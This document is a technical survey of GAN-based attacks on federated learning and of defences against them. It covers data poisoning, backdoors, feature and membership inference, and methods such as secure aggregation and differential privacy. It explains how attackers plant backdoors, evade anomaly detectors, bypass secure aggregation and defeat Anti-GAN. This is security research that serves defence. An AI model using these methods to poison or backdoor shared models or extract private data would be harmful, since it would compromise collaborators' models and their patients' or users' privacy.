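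An attacker can scale up a malicious update without a GAN. *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack by Bagdasaryan and others that can plant a backdoor in a single round. Its training loss penalizes updates that look abnormal, so the attacker can trade some success for a lower risk of detection. Bhagoji and others scale up only the part of the update that serves the attacker's goal.

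Scaling an update is model poisoning and requires control of the client's training software, whereas anyone who can feed false images to an unmodified phone app can poison its data. A scaled update is also easy to notice. In the example, it is ten times its normal size, and a server that caps the size of updates would remove most of the benefit. Secure aggregation makes this cap harder to enforce.

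### Label-flipping and backdoors

The 2019 attack is a form of label-flipping, which changes how the model classifies ordinary inputs. Once the model classifies real 3s as 8s, the attacker doesn't have to alter any inputs. An attacker could use this to make a factory's inspection system mistake one defect for another. But the damage appears in any test that includes the affected class. On a balanced test of ten digits, misclassifying every 3 lowers accuracy on 3s to zero and overall accuracy by up to ten percentage points.

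A backdoor can leave both figures almost unchanged, but the attacker has to get the trigger into the input.

Papers don't always distinguish backdoor attacks, which rely on a trigger, from targeted attacks that don't. Shen and colleagues use "backdoor" for any attack that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer for a particular target, such as mistaking one person for another, even without a trigger. *PoisonGAN* covers attacks with and without triggers, so a success rate quoted from it is hard to interpret unless the citing paper specifies the kind of attack.

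Two other GAN attacks plant true backdoors. *Federated Learning Backdoor Attack Scheme Based on Generative Adversarial Network* describes Bac_GAN, which uses a GAN to put triggers into clean samples. *Privacy Inference-Empowered Stealthy Backdoor Attack* (2023) uses a GAN to synthesise poisoned data when clients hold different mixtures of classes, and can supply these data to existing backdoor attacks. The synthetic data could help by adding classes the attacker lacks. An attacker who has only images of cats can put the trigger only on cats, and the model may not learn to respond to it on a truck. The attack was effective in the paper's tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and faces from YouTube videos.

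### What the generated images add

In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) tested an attack that used mislabelled GAN images but didn't target a particular class. They gave each client seven of the ten MNIST digits and made a quarter of the clients malicious. Each malicious client used a conditional GAN to generate the three digits it lacked and labelled them as digits it had.

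The attack had little effect on six of the eight kinds of model tested and was somewhat effective on the other two, both based on decision trees. In the same experiments, flipping the labels of real images did moderate damage in some cases. Tampering directly with the parameters made three kinds of neural network no more accurate than guessing.

The weak result is not surprising. With 100 clients and the digits spread evenly, about eight malicious clients would mislabel any given digit, while about 53 honest clients would train on correctly labelled examples of it. Each attacker also poisoned only three digits, so the comparison with ordinary label-flipping isn't quite fair.

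*A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure* (2024) reports a separate test in which PoisonGAN added little to plain label-flipping. This is expected if the attackers already have real images of the class they want misclassified, because the generator then replaces those images with worse ones. To measure what a GAN adds, researchers would have to compare attackers who have real images of the class, only generated images, or none.

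### VagueGAN's noisy images

The 2024 paper is mainly about VagueGAN, an attack that Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) introduced. It shares only its name with the image-generator attack by Faisal and Jhuma.

VagueGAN uses a suppression factor, κ, to weaken the usual contest between generator and discriminator, so the generator's images stay noisy but still look plausible. The attacker trains on these images with the original labels, which lowers the global model's overall accuracy.

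VagueGAN is neither a label-flipping attack nor a backdoor. The attacker doesn't choose a class to be misclassified, and so doesn't need images of classes that only other clients hold. The attacker can vary the quality of the generated images. Noisier images do more harm, but they also make the client's update easier to recognise as abnormal.

The researchers tested the attack on five datasets, with 5% to 30% of clients malicious, and found it more damaging and harder to detect than earlier attacks. They measured success by the loss of accuracy, which can exaggerate the effect of the poison. If 30% of clients switch to noisy images, the model also loses 30% of its clean data. A run in which those clients drop out would show how much of the damage comes from the poison. The researchers also found that a GAN's outputs are unusually consistent, and they used this weakness to build a model-consistency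 defence.

VagueGAN can also be used on data other than pictures. *Federated Learning Under Attack* (Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, 2025) tested it on computer-network data with one malicious client in ten, alongside label-flipping and an attack that alters features.

### PoiCGAN's joint change of images and labels

*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) attacks image classifiers for industrial inspection. The attacker picks a source class, such as one kind of steel defect, and the target label the model should give it. Unlike the attacker in the 2019 paper, the attacker here already has images of the source class. A conditional GAN learns to generate similar images when given the target label, so every poisoned sample comes with its false label.

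The discriminator's loss is

L_D = −E[log D(x_i | y_i)] − E[log D(x_s | t)] − E[log(1 − D(G(z | t) | t))]

Here x_s is a real source-class image, t is the target label, and x_i is a real image from any other class with its correct label y_i. The second term trains the discriminator to accept source-class images labeled t as real, so the generator learns to produce such images. Real target-class images also carry the label t, so an ideal generator would produce some correctly labeled target-class images too.

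An undertrained GAN produces images that lack clear features of the source class. If training goes on too long, the images become nearly identical to real ones and the attack turns into plain label-flipping. Liu and colleagues found that the attack then succeeded less often, which they attribute to a sharper conflict with the honest clients' data. They chose 200 training rounds, which gave 80% success on a set of material textures.

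The experiment had 20 clients, eight of them malicious, and the server picked ten clients per round. From round 50 to 200, the malicious clients trained only on poisoned images. They didn't scale their updates, because scaling greatly reduced accuracy on the main task, though it raised the attack's success rate.

With no defence in place, PoiCGAN had an average success rate of 84.0% over three datasets, 15.6 to 30.8 percentage points higher than three older attacks. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 83.97% as the improvement over those attacks. PoiCGAN lowered average accuracy on the main task from 94.0% to 85.1%, while the older attacks lowered it by more than 20 points.

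The researchers then tested three defences, each on a different dataset. FLAME groups updates to exclude suspicious ones and adds noise, RLR adjusts the learning rate in response to abnormal updates, and Krum favours updates close to most of the others.

| Dataset | Defence | Best older attack | PoiCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-line faults | FLAME | 13.0% | 56.5% |
| Steel defects | RLR | 55.0% | 70.0% |
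| Material textures | Krum | 25.0% | 75.0% |

The power-line test set has only 20 to 33 images per class, and the figures of 56.5% and 13.0% correspond to 13 and 3 images out of 23. PoiCGAN's advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 74%. Also, Krum's guarantee covers at most three attackers among ten clients, and an average round here had four.

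The main-task accuracy probably makes the attack look stealthier than it is. Under FLAME, it was 86.2%, slightly below the 88.4% of a clean model. But the full test set has 146 images, and no whole number of correct answers out of 146 gives 86.2%, while 106 out of 123 does. The researchers therefore seem to have left out the 23 source-class images. With those included, the model could have classified at most 116 of the 146 images correctly, or 79.5%. An operator who checked each class separately would see the problem immediately.

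Liu and colleagues also reduced each model to two numbers and measured the distance between the average malicious model and the average honest one. On the power-line data, this distance was less than a fifth as large for PoiCGAN as for any older attack. PoiCGAN's malicious models still formed a distinct cluster, and a detector can separate two nearby groups if each is compact.

### Attackers, classes and rounds

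PoiCGAN's 40% share of malicious clients might be possible if a few companies train a model together, but eight of 20 would have to collude. In a service with 10,000 phones, 4,000 would have to be malicious. Some attacks need far fewer malicious clients. Shen and colleagues cite work by Fung and others in which two fake clients reached a 96.2% success rate without a GAN.

The attackers had more influence in these tests than their 40% share of clients suggests. The steel dataset has six equally common defects, so about one-sixth of an honest client's images belong to the source class. If all clients train on the same number of images, the six honest clients together contribute one client's worth of correctly labelled source images, while the four attackers contribute up to four clients' worth of poisoned ones. False labels then outnumber true ones by up to four to one, which helps explain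 why the attack didn't need scaling.

The overlap between clients' classes matters just as much when the attacker has to generate the missing class. Suppose the attacker adds 100 generated 3s labelled 8. If nine honest clients each hold 100 real 3s, the true labels outnumber the false ones by nine to one, and the model will probably still classify 3s correctly if the attacker doesn't scale its update. If only one honest client holds 3s, there are as many false labels as true ones. Shen and colleagues note that many poisoning studies assume each client trains on a single class, which gives the attacker this advantage.

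They also point out that most poisoning attacks rely on repeated participation, but a real service may rarely select the same client twice. An attacker who is selected less often has fewer versions of the global model to learn from and fewer chances to upload poisoned updates. Training by honest clients can also undo the damage. When Mapakshi and colleagues flipped the labels of real images, attacks in the middle three of ten rounds had little effect on the final model, while attacks in the last three did more harm.

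Liu and colleagues used 128-by-128-pixel images, much larger than MNIST's 28 by 28, but their GAN learned from real images of the source class. An attacker without such images has to learn the class from the shared classifier alone. Hitaj and colleagues got clear digits this way, but only vague images of horses. Images that vague may not be good enough to change how a model classifies real photographs of the class.

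## How feature inference differs from the other three attacks

An attacker can use the same generator for different attacks, so the way it was built doesn't identify the attack. Suppose ten hospitals use federated learning to train a classifier that recognises lung diseases in scans. One malicious hospital has no scans of fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, but several of the others do. In each round, it copies the global model and trains a generator to make scans that the copy classifies as fibrosis, as Hitaj and colleagues did with digits. Once the generated scans look convincing, the hospital can use them to approximate what the others' private scans look like, to supply data for membership inference or to poison the global model.

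- It can keep the images to learn what fibrosis looks like in other hospitals' scans. This is feature inference.
- It can use them to train a classifier of members and non-members, then run a particular patient's scan through that classifier. This is attempted membership inference.
- It can label them "healthy", train on them and upload the update, so that the shared model misses fibrosis in real patients. This is poisoning. If it marks the images first, so that the model misreads only marked scans, it plants a backdoor.
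- It can wait until training ends and alter a real patient's scan so that the finished model classifies it as healthy. This is an adversarial attack.

Altering a real scan requires a different generator, such as AdvGAN's, which takes an image and outputs a small change to it. The hospital could also search the original generator's output for a fibrosis scan that the model classifies as healthy, but a radiologist would have to confirm that the scan shows fibrosis.

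### Five questions

A reader can classify any GAN-based attack by asking five questions.

1. What does the attacker end up with? This usually decides the category, and the other answers help to check it.
2. Does it happen during or after training? The attack by Hitaj and colleagues works only during training, because it needs a model that is still learning from the victim.
3. Which network acts as the discriminator, and what does it judge? The malicious hospital's discriminator judges whether a scan looks like fibrosis. It has never learned to judge whether a hospital trained on that scan.
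4. Is the generator's output the result or a means? An attacker who wants to see private data wants the images themselves. An attacker who poisons a model wants them only for their effect on it.
5. What measurement would show success? If a paper claims one kind of attack but measures another, its evidence doesn't support the claim.

| Question | Feature inference | Membership inference | Poisoning and backdoors | Adversarial examples |
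|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker end up with? | Images or values that reveal private data | A yes or no about a record the attacker already has | A model that behaves differently | An input that an unchanged model misreads |
| During or after training? | Usually during federated training | Usually after, but a client can do it during training | During training; the attacker uses a backdoor afterwards | After training |
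| What does the discriminator judge? | The shared classifier judges whether an image fits the class | A GAN's discriminator judges whether a record looks like training data; a shared classifier judges only its class | The shared classifier judges class, or a separate network judges realism | A separate network judges whether an image looks real; the target judges its label |
| Result or means? | Result | Means | Means | Result |
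| What would show success? | A closer match to the private data than the attacker could get without the victim's model or updates | Members found at a low false-positive rate, with non-members from the same class | Success rate on real inputs and accuracy on clean ones, compared with an unattacked model | Success rate at a stated perturbation size, or with labels checked by people |

Some attacks use a generator without a discriminator. The bank's generator in vertical federated learning learns from the shared model's predictions, and GGL searches for an image that matches the victim's update. For these attacks, the third question becomes what the generator's output has to match.

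Vassilev and colleagues' NIST taxonomy (2025) also classifies attacks by the attacker's goal and the stage of training, along with the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. Its discussion of privacy focuses on attacks against deployed models, so an attack that works only during training is harder to classify.

To compare results across different kinds of attack, a reader needs to subtract what the attacker could have guessed. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, define privacy attacks as games and measure the attacker's advantage:

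advantage = (s − g) / (1 − g)

Here s is the attacker's success rate and g is the rate the attacker could reach without access to the model. Suppose the malicious hospital guesses membership correctly 60% of the time on a balanced test. Its advantage is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.2. Suppose it also infers the sex of fibrosis patients with 76% accuracy, and 70% of them are men. Always answering "male" would be right 70% of the time, so the advantage is (0.76 − 0.70) / 0.30, which is also 0.2.

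### Why reconstruction does not establish membership

A generator that had learned fibrosis perfectly would be the same whichever fibrosis patients the hospitals had trained on, so it couldn't reveal who those patients were.

Suppose the members' scans are a random sample of all fibrosis scans, and the non-members' scans are another sample from the same population. The attacker gives each scan x a score s(x) for how closely it resembles the generator's output. A perfect generator's output follows the distribution of the whole population, so members and non-members get the same range of scores. For any threshold t,

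Pr[s(x) ≥ t | member] = Pr[s(x) ≥ t | non-member]

The true-positive rate equals the false-positive rate. If the attacker tests 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members and flags the closest 10%, the attacker will flag about 100 of each. A better generator doesn't help, because its samples get closer to both groups.

A generator reveals membership only if its outputs resemble its training records more than other records of the same kind. The Monte Carlo attack and GAN-Leaks test for this flaw in generators trained directly on the members' data. The malicious hospital trains its generator without seeing any other hospital's scans. The generator's outputs could resemble members' scans more closely only if the shared classifier had memorised details of those scans and passed them on through its gradients.

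Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, found no evidence that the GAN attack can distinguish a training image from another image of the same class. When they tried it on a classifier that labels photographs by gender, the generator produced a generic female face, from which nobody could tell whether a particular woman's photograph was in the training data. They argue that a privacy violation requires the attacker to learn more about the training records than about other members of their class.

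The older, GAN-free form of model inversion has the same limitation. Shokri and colleagues discuss an attack that used a drug-dosing model to infer patients' genetic markers. It worked almost equally well on patients outside the training data, because the link between genes and dosage holds for everyone. The inferences were about 4% more accurate for members, but an attacker would have to know who the members were to measure that difference.

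Feature inference can also succeed where membership inference fails. Hitaj and colleagues got clear digits from a classifier trained on MNIST, while the membership attack by Shokri and colleagues had a precision of only 51.7% on MNIST, compared with 50% for guessing. On CIFAR-10, the generated horses were vague, but the membership attack did much better than guessing. These experiments used different models and attackers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The pattern is plausible, though, because when all the images in a class look alike, a generator can easily learn what they look like, but a model is less likely to memorise individual images.

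Membership inference attacks also often flag non-members that lie close to a member, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They conclude that current attacks can find a group of similar records that a model has memorised, but can't reliably identify which of those records it was trained on.

### When a reconstruction does reveal membership

Reconstructing an exact training record is different from producing a representative of its class. Levi and Dagan (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* that an attack that outputs actual training records also shows that each one was in the training set. Diana and colleagues' attack on income data outputs such records.

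The copy must also be too detailed to match by chance. A scan that matches a patient's scan pixel for pixel is strong evidence, but a row with only an age, a sex and a marital status could match many people. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) count data extraction as one of three methods that can provide sound proof. The other two are watermarks and canaries, which are special records that a data owner plants to test for later. They argue that ordinary membership inference can't provide such proof for a large model trained on web data, because nobody can measure its false-positive rate without knowing what the model would do if it hadn't trained on the data.

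A class representative, such as a typical fibrosis scan, doesn't identify any of the hospitals' patients. If each class contains only one person, as in a face recogniser, the representative can reveal that person's participation, but not which photographs the model trained on.

An attacker who can test membership usually can't reconstruct records. Salem and colleagues prove that a membership attack can always be converted into a reconstruction attack, but their conversion divides the advantage by the number of possible records. A record with 20 yes-or-no fields has 1,048,576 possible values, so a membership advantage of 0.5 becomes a reconstruction advantage of about one in two million.

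Levi and Dagan found a stronger conversion for an attacker who designs the data distribution. The attacker draws up a list of n²/δ candidates, where n is the number of training records and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The training records come from this list, and the attacker runs the membership test on every candidate. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the list has 100 million entries, and the test needs a false-positive rate of roughly δ²/n², or one in ten billion. At the 0.1% rate common in membership research, it would wrongly flag about 100,000 candidates, 100 times the number of training records. The malicious hospital can't use this method because it can't choose which scans its rivals' patients have.

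### How surveys use the terms

A generator reveals less about membership as its samples become harder to distinguish from clients' training data. The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* nevertheless treats a generator whose samples are indistinguishable from that data as a way to establish membership.

All five questions lead to the conclusion that this attack is feature inference. It gives the attacker synthetic samples during training. The shared model isn't used to determine membership, and the natural measure of success is how much the samples reveal about the private data. A table in the survey describes the goal of GAN-based inference as generating synthetic data that reveal a distribution, and lists membership inference separately. The survey's medical example, in which a malicious client infers patients' conditions, also concerns the content of the data.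 The survey's claim could hold for a generator that had memorised individual records, but showing this would require a test on members and non-members.

The same survey also lists GAN-based attacks under poisoning, which is reasonable because PoisonGAN uses a generator to poison a model. But the term "GAN attack" then describes the attacker's tool rather than the attacker's aim. The survey classifies the attacker as an outsider in its table of security attacks and as an insider in its table of privacy attacks. In the attacks it describes, the attacker is a client, and therefore an insider.

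Other papers disagree about what to call the attack by Hitaj and colleagues. Zhang and Luo (2020), in *Exploiting Defenses against GAN-Based Feature Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, call it feature inference, treat model inversion as a synonym and keep membership inference separate. They describe the attacker as reconstructing the victim's private images, but Hitaj and colleagues state that their generated face was not in the training set. *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (2021) classifies the attack as property inference because it reveals only properties of a whole class.

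Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2022), in *Federated and Transfer Learning*, call this attack GAN reconstruction and reserve "feature inference" for filling in the missing fields of a partly known record. They also define membership inference as determining whether a sample belongs to the training dataset or to a certain class. Recognising a handwritten 3 would count as membership inference by that definition. So would the declared-label attack by Chen and colleagues, although it can't distinguish the victim's 3s from anyone else's.

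### Mixed cases

Some attacks use one category of attack to carry out another, so a reader has to classify them by aim and by effect.

In the attack by Hitaj and colleagues, the mislabelled uploads poison the shared model, because they change what it learns. But the attacker sends them to make the victim reveal more, so the attack as a whole is feature inference.

The choice of false label can indicate the attacker's aim. If the malicious hospital wants clearer images of fibrosis, it can give its fakes any label that forces the other hospitals' models to separate them from real fibrosis scans, including one that nobody else uses. If it wants the model to miss fibrosis, it must use "healthy" or another label that would mislead a doctor. Researchers can measure the two effects separately by repeating the training without the false uploads and comparing how much the generated images reveal in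 each run and how often the model recognises real fibrosis scans.

An operator who sees only the drop in accuracy might treat the incident as poisoning and restore an earlier version of the model. That would repair the classifier, but the malicious hospital would still have its generator and what it had learned about the other hospitals' scans.

Membership inference can also be a step towards feature inference. Hallaji and colleagues describe an attacker who knows all but one field of a record, fills in each possible value and runs a membership test on every version. The attacker takes the missing value from the version that the test identifies as a member. Salem and colleagues give a similar conversion that divides the membership advantage by the number of possible values, so an advantage of 0.30 would become 0.075 for a field with four possible values.

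| Attack | Aim | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| False labels used by Hitaj and colleagues | Feature inference | Feature inference and poisoning |
| PoisonGAN | Poisoning | Poisoning, plus feature inference if the images reveal private data |
| Active attack by Nasr and colleagues | Membership inference | Membership inference, with some interference in training |
| Membership tests on a partly known record | Feature inference | Feature inference, if the tests work |
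| Declared-label attack by Chen and colleagues | Membership inference | Recognition of a class that the victim had already declared |

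## Which defences work against which attack

No defence stops all GAN-based attacks, because attackers use GANs in different ways. For example, if hospitals training a global model together hide their individual updates from the server, the server can't run mGAN-AI, which needs those updates. A malicious hospital can still attack, because its generator learns from the global model.

| Defence | Helps against | Leaves open | Main cost |
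|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | A server that inspects individual updates | Malicious clients; leaks from the combined model | More traffic; the server can't check updates |
| Record-level differential privacy | Membership inference; reconstruction of single records | Features that many records share | Accuracy |
| User-level differential privacy | Inference about one client; one client's poison | Features that many clients share | Accuracy, especially with few clients |
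| Anti-GAN | Generators that learn how private images look | Attackers who undo the mixing; poisoning | Accuracy; each client trains a GAN |
| Adversarial regularisation, privGAN | Membership inference | Feature inference; poisoning | Accuracy or image quality |
| Model-consistency check | Clients that train on poisoned data | Privacy attacks | The server must see individual updates |
| Trigger recovery | Backdoors | Label-flipping; triggers that vary or blend in | Computation; some clean data |
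| Defense-GAN | Adversarial examples from attackers unaware of it | Attackers who know about it | Slow classification |
| Adversarial training | Small changes of the kind used in training | Larger changes and newly generated images | Longer training; some accuracy |

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server add up the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) do this with masks, which are random numbers that cancel out in the sum.

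1. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for every parameter.
2. One client in the pair adds the number to its update, and the other subtracts it.
3. The clients send only their masked updates.
4. The server adds these up, and the masks disappear.

Suppose three clients have updates of 6, 0 and −3. The first and second share the mask 40, the first and third share 17, and the second and third share 25. They send 6 + 40 + 17 = 63, 0 − 40 + 25 = −15 and −3 − 17 − 25 = −45. The server can't read the updates from these numbers, but they add up to 3, as the original updates do. The real protocol uses arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a masked value looks random.

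If a client loses its connection, its masks no longer cancel, so the clients hold shares of each other's secrets that let the server remove the leftover masks. A second mask stops the server from exposing a client's data by falsely reporting that the client dropped out. With about 1,000 clients and a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection.

In secure aggregation, the work of exchanging secrets grows with the square of the number of clients. Choi, Sohn and colleagues (2020), in *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, had each client exchange secrets with only some of the others, which used 20% to 30% of the resources that a full exchange needs. When they ran model inversion on the AT&T faces, it revealed a face from an ordinary update but not from a masked one. However, the server also receives the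 sum of the updates, which can still leak information.

In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a server that saw only combined gradients from a language model could extract information about the distribution of the clients' medical data. A server can also compare sums from different rounds. If some feature of each client's update stays roughly constant, and the server sees A + B = 5, B + C = 7 and A + C = 6, it can work out that A is 2, B is 3 and C is 4. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) separates clients' contributions in this way to learn about individual clients.

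Secure aggregation blocks the passive form of mGAN-AI, but a server that breaks the protocol could still recover the updates it needs by sending clients different models. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed that a server can get around secure aggregation this way, however many clients take part. If the server rigs every other client's model to produce an update of zero, the sum is the victim's update. Clients can prevent this by checking that they all received the same model.

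The masks also do not prevent leaks from the finished model. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) makes this point about medical data from several institutions and tests the released result separately for membership leakage.

Hiding clients' updates from the server also hides any poison in them, and Wang and colleagues point out that the server can no longer judge whether an update is useful. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) sorts clients into random subgroups and lets the server inspect each subgroup's total. With 100 clients in subgroups of ten, each total combines ten updates instead of 100. This makes a malicious client's poison easier to detect, but it also gives each honest client fewer others to hide among. *BaFFLe* (2020) has clients examine the global model for backdoors, which requires no access to individual updates,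 but malicious clients can lie about what they find.

### Record-level and user-level privacy

DP-SGD is the usual way to train with record-level differential privacy. At each step, it limits the length of every record's gradient, averages the gradients and adds random noise. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, measured its effect on classifiers that decide whether a photograph shows a hot dog, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

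| Model | No privacy | ε = 50 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained from scratch | 58.4% | 58.8% | 56.2% |
| ResNet50, pretrained | 88.6% | 86.6% | 84.4% |
| DINOv2, pretrained | 97.2% | 96.8% | 96.4% |

The two pretrained models lost little accuracy, but the researchers trained only their final layers. Training a whole network privately is harder because the noise affects many more parameters. *Federated Learning With Individualized Privacy Through Client Sampling* (2025) reports a significant drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with privacy budgets of 10, 20 and 30 for different groups.

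Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also tried to reconstruct an MNIST digit from a gradient. They got a recognisable digit without protection and noise with DP-SGD at ε = 8. Their attack had no generator and did not try to remove the noise. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (2025) describes an attack that cuts out redundant parts of the gradient and denoises the result. It recovers training samples even from clients that limit their gradients and add noise. The failure of a standard attack is therefore weak evidence that a given amount of noise is enough.

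They also tested PDP-SGD, a variant that its designers present as differentially private. It improved accuracy on all three models, but the attacker's reconstruction was as good as with no defence. The version they tested adds a penalty to the loss instead of random noise to the gradient. With their settings, the penalty's weight was only 0.0001, so it is unsurprising that the attacker could still recover the digit from the gradient.

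User-level differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in all of one user's records, as *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025) explains, so it covers a person with many photographs. Under record-level privacy, that person's protection weakens as ε adds up. DP-SGD also has a small allowance for failure, δ, which for k records grows to

δ_k = δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ten photographs, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the allowance rises to about 0.13, too high to offer much protection.

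The server can provide user-level privacy by limiting the length of each client's whole update and adding noise to the sum. Suppose the limit is 1, the model has a million parameters and the noise added to each parameter has a standard deviation of 1. A client's update then changes a typical parameter by at most about 0.001. After averaging, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 with ten hospitals, which is far larger than their updates, and 0.0001 with 10,000 phones, which is small enough to train a useful model.

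The length limit also shrinks poisoned updates that an attacker has scaled up, and the privacy guarantee restricts how much any one client can change the model. Many malicious clients together can still have a large effect. User-level privacy does not hide what clients have in common. If thousands of clients hold images of the digit 3, the model can learn to recognise a 3 and an attacker can train a generator to draw one, though the drawing should reveal almost nothing about any one client.

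Record-level privacy is enough if each patient has one scan and the threat is membership inference. If each patient has several scans, the hospitals should protect all of them together. Protecting a whole hospital as one user would hide even more, but with only ten hospitals it would require far too much noise for the model to be useful.

### Anti-GAN

Zhang and Luo designed Anti-GAN for a client that wants to stop the attack by Hitaj and colleagues without help from the server. The client trains on images altered so that people can't recognise them but the shared model can still learn the classes.

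1. The client trains a conditional GAN on its own images. The discriminator compares low-level features of the real and generated images, such as edges and textures, instead of the images themselves. The first layer of a classifier already trained on ImageNet extracts these features.
2. During this training, a second loss makes small windows of each generated image noisy.
3. The client mixes each real image x with a generated image x′ of the same class, x̂ = μx + (1 − μ)x′, and uses each real image only once.
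4. It trains the shared model on the mixed images with the correct labels.

The loss in step 2 is

L_obf = Σ (Var(w_i) − v_e)²

where Var(w_i) is the variance of the pixels in window i and v_e is the variance the client wants. With v_e = 0.4, a blank window has a variance of 0 and adds 0.16 to the loss, while a window with a variance of 0.3 adds only 0.01. The generator therefore has most to gain by filling flat areas with noise.

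Zhang and Luo removed one part at a time on MNIST and measured the share of the original accuracy that the shared model lost.

| Version | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Full Anti-GAN | 5.0% |
| No window-variance loss | 4.1% |
| No feature matching | 11.0% |
| No mixing with real images | 22.4% |

Without the window-variance loss, the attacker recovered clear digits. Without mixing, the attacker learned nothing recognisable, but the model lost more than a fifth of its accuracy. Even the full version noticeably reduces accuracy. If the original model was 99% accurate, a 5% loss would bring it down to 94% and produce six times as many errors.

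The researchers tested a stronger attacker than Hitaj and colleagues did by training the attacker's GAN directly on the defender's training images. The attacker recovered some recognisable MNIST digits, which became clearer as the share of the real image, μ, increased. On CIFAR-10, the attacker recovered little at any setting. But Hitaj and colleagues got only vague images of horses from an undefended CIFAR-10 model, so this result needs to be compared with the same attack on unprotected images.

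### Unrecognisable images and informed attackers

Zhang and Luo compare the generated image to a one-time mask and argue that an attacker who doesn't know it can't separate the real image from the mixture. The masks in secure aggregation hide a number completely because they are uniformly random and the arithmetic wraps around, neither of which is true of Anti-GAN's masks.

Zhang and Luo used 0.6 as one value of μ. At that value, if a black-and-white digit has pixel values of −1 and 1, a real pixel of 1 becomes at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 after mixing, whatever the generated image contains, and a real pixel of −1 becomes at most −0.2. An attacker who obtains the mixed image can therefore recover the whole digit from the sign of each pixel. MNIST digits also have some grey pixels, but most of each image is close to black or white.

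Photographs contain too many intermediate values for this trick to work. An attacker who knows the defence could instead run Anti-GAN on public photographs, train a network to turn the mixed versions back into the originals, and apply that network to whatever the attack recovers from the victim. Zhang and Luo didn't test such an attacker.

Another network may also be able to extract private information from a mixed image that looks like noise to a person. The shared model has to learn from the mixed images how to recognise real ones, so they must contain information that distinguishes one class from another. If the classes are people, that information may be enough to identify someone. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) measures leakage by what a reconstruction means as well as how it looks, which would be a better test here than whether a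 person can recognise the image. Until someone tries these attacks, the Anti-GAN results are evidence of protection only against an attacker who looks at a generator's raw output.

### Training against membership inference

Adversarial regularisation, which Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr proposed in 2018, trains a classifier together with an attack model that learns to distinguish the classifier's outputs on training records from those on other records. The classifier learns to predict correctly while making the two sets of outputs hard to tell apart. This can stop it from treating training records differently, but it still learns what each class looks like, so feature inference remains possible. Liwei Song and Prateek Mittal later found that simple attacks based on the classifier's confidence worked better against this defence than the original tests had suggested.

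Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *PrivGAN*, adapted the idea for someone who wants to publish a GAN.

1. The developer splits the training data at random into N parts and trains a separate generator and discriminator on each.
2. A further network, the privacy discriminator, guesses which generator made each image.
3. Every generator learns to fool both its own discriminator and the privacy discriminator.

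A generator that copies its own part of the data is easy to identify, so the third step discourages memorisation. The constant λ sets the weight given to fooling the privacy discriminator. Mukherjee and colleagues ran LOGAN's white-box attack on GANs with two generators, each trained on 10% of a dataset. The table shows the share of records labelled as members that were in fact members, which would be 10% with guessing.

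| Dataset | Ordinary GAN | privGAN, λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.7% | 14.4% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 52.7% | 19.2% | 19.2% | 9.5% |
| LFW faces | 72.4% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.3% | 56.8% | 42.4% | 15.4% |

They also calculated the highest accuracy that any attack based on a discriminator's scores could reach. For CIFAR-10 at λ = 10, an ideal attacker could tell members from non-members about 62% of the time on a balanced test, compared with about 96% for the ordinary GAN. Some leakage may therefore remain even when a particular attack does little better than guessing.

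Higher values of λ made the images worse and some classes too common. With λ at 0.1 and 1, classifiers trained on the generated MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images were almost as accurate as those trained on images from an ordinary GAN. privGAN gives no formal guarantee, and *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* adds that it needs much more computation and works poorly on small datasets, because it divides them further. Small datasets also leak the most. That paper's own defence, MEGAN, avoids splitting the data because it changes only the GAN's loss function.

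A publisher can also keep the discriminator private, which blocks the attack in the table with no drawback. The privacy discriminator should stay private too, since an attacker could use it to infer membership.

### Detecting poisoned updates and backdoors

Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, look for malicious clients by examining clients' models over time. They identify abnormal clients using two statistical measures based on the consistency of VagueGAN's output. In their tests, this check identified poisoned data better than older defences did.

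The check requires the server to see each client's model, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. An attacker who knows about the check could mix real images with generated ones or retrain the GAN between rounds. False alarms matter too. If 100 of 10,000 clients are malicious, a check that catches 90% of them and flags 5% of honest clients would exclude 90 attackers and 495 honest clients. Those honest clients may be the ones with the most unusual data.

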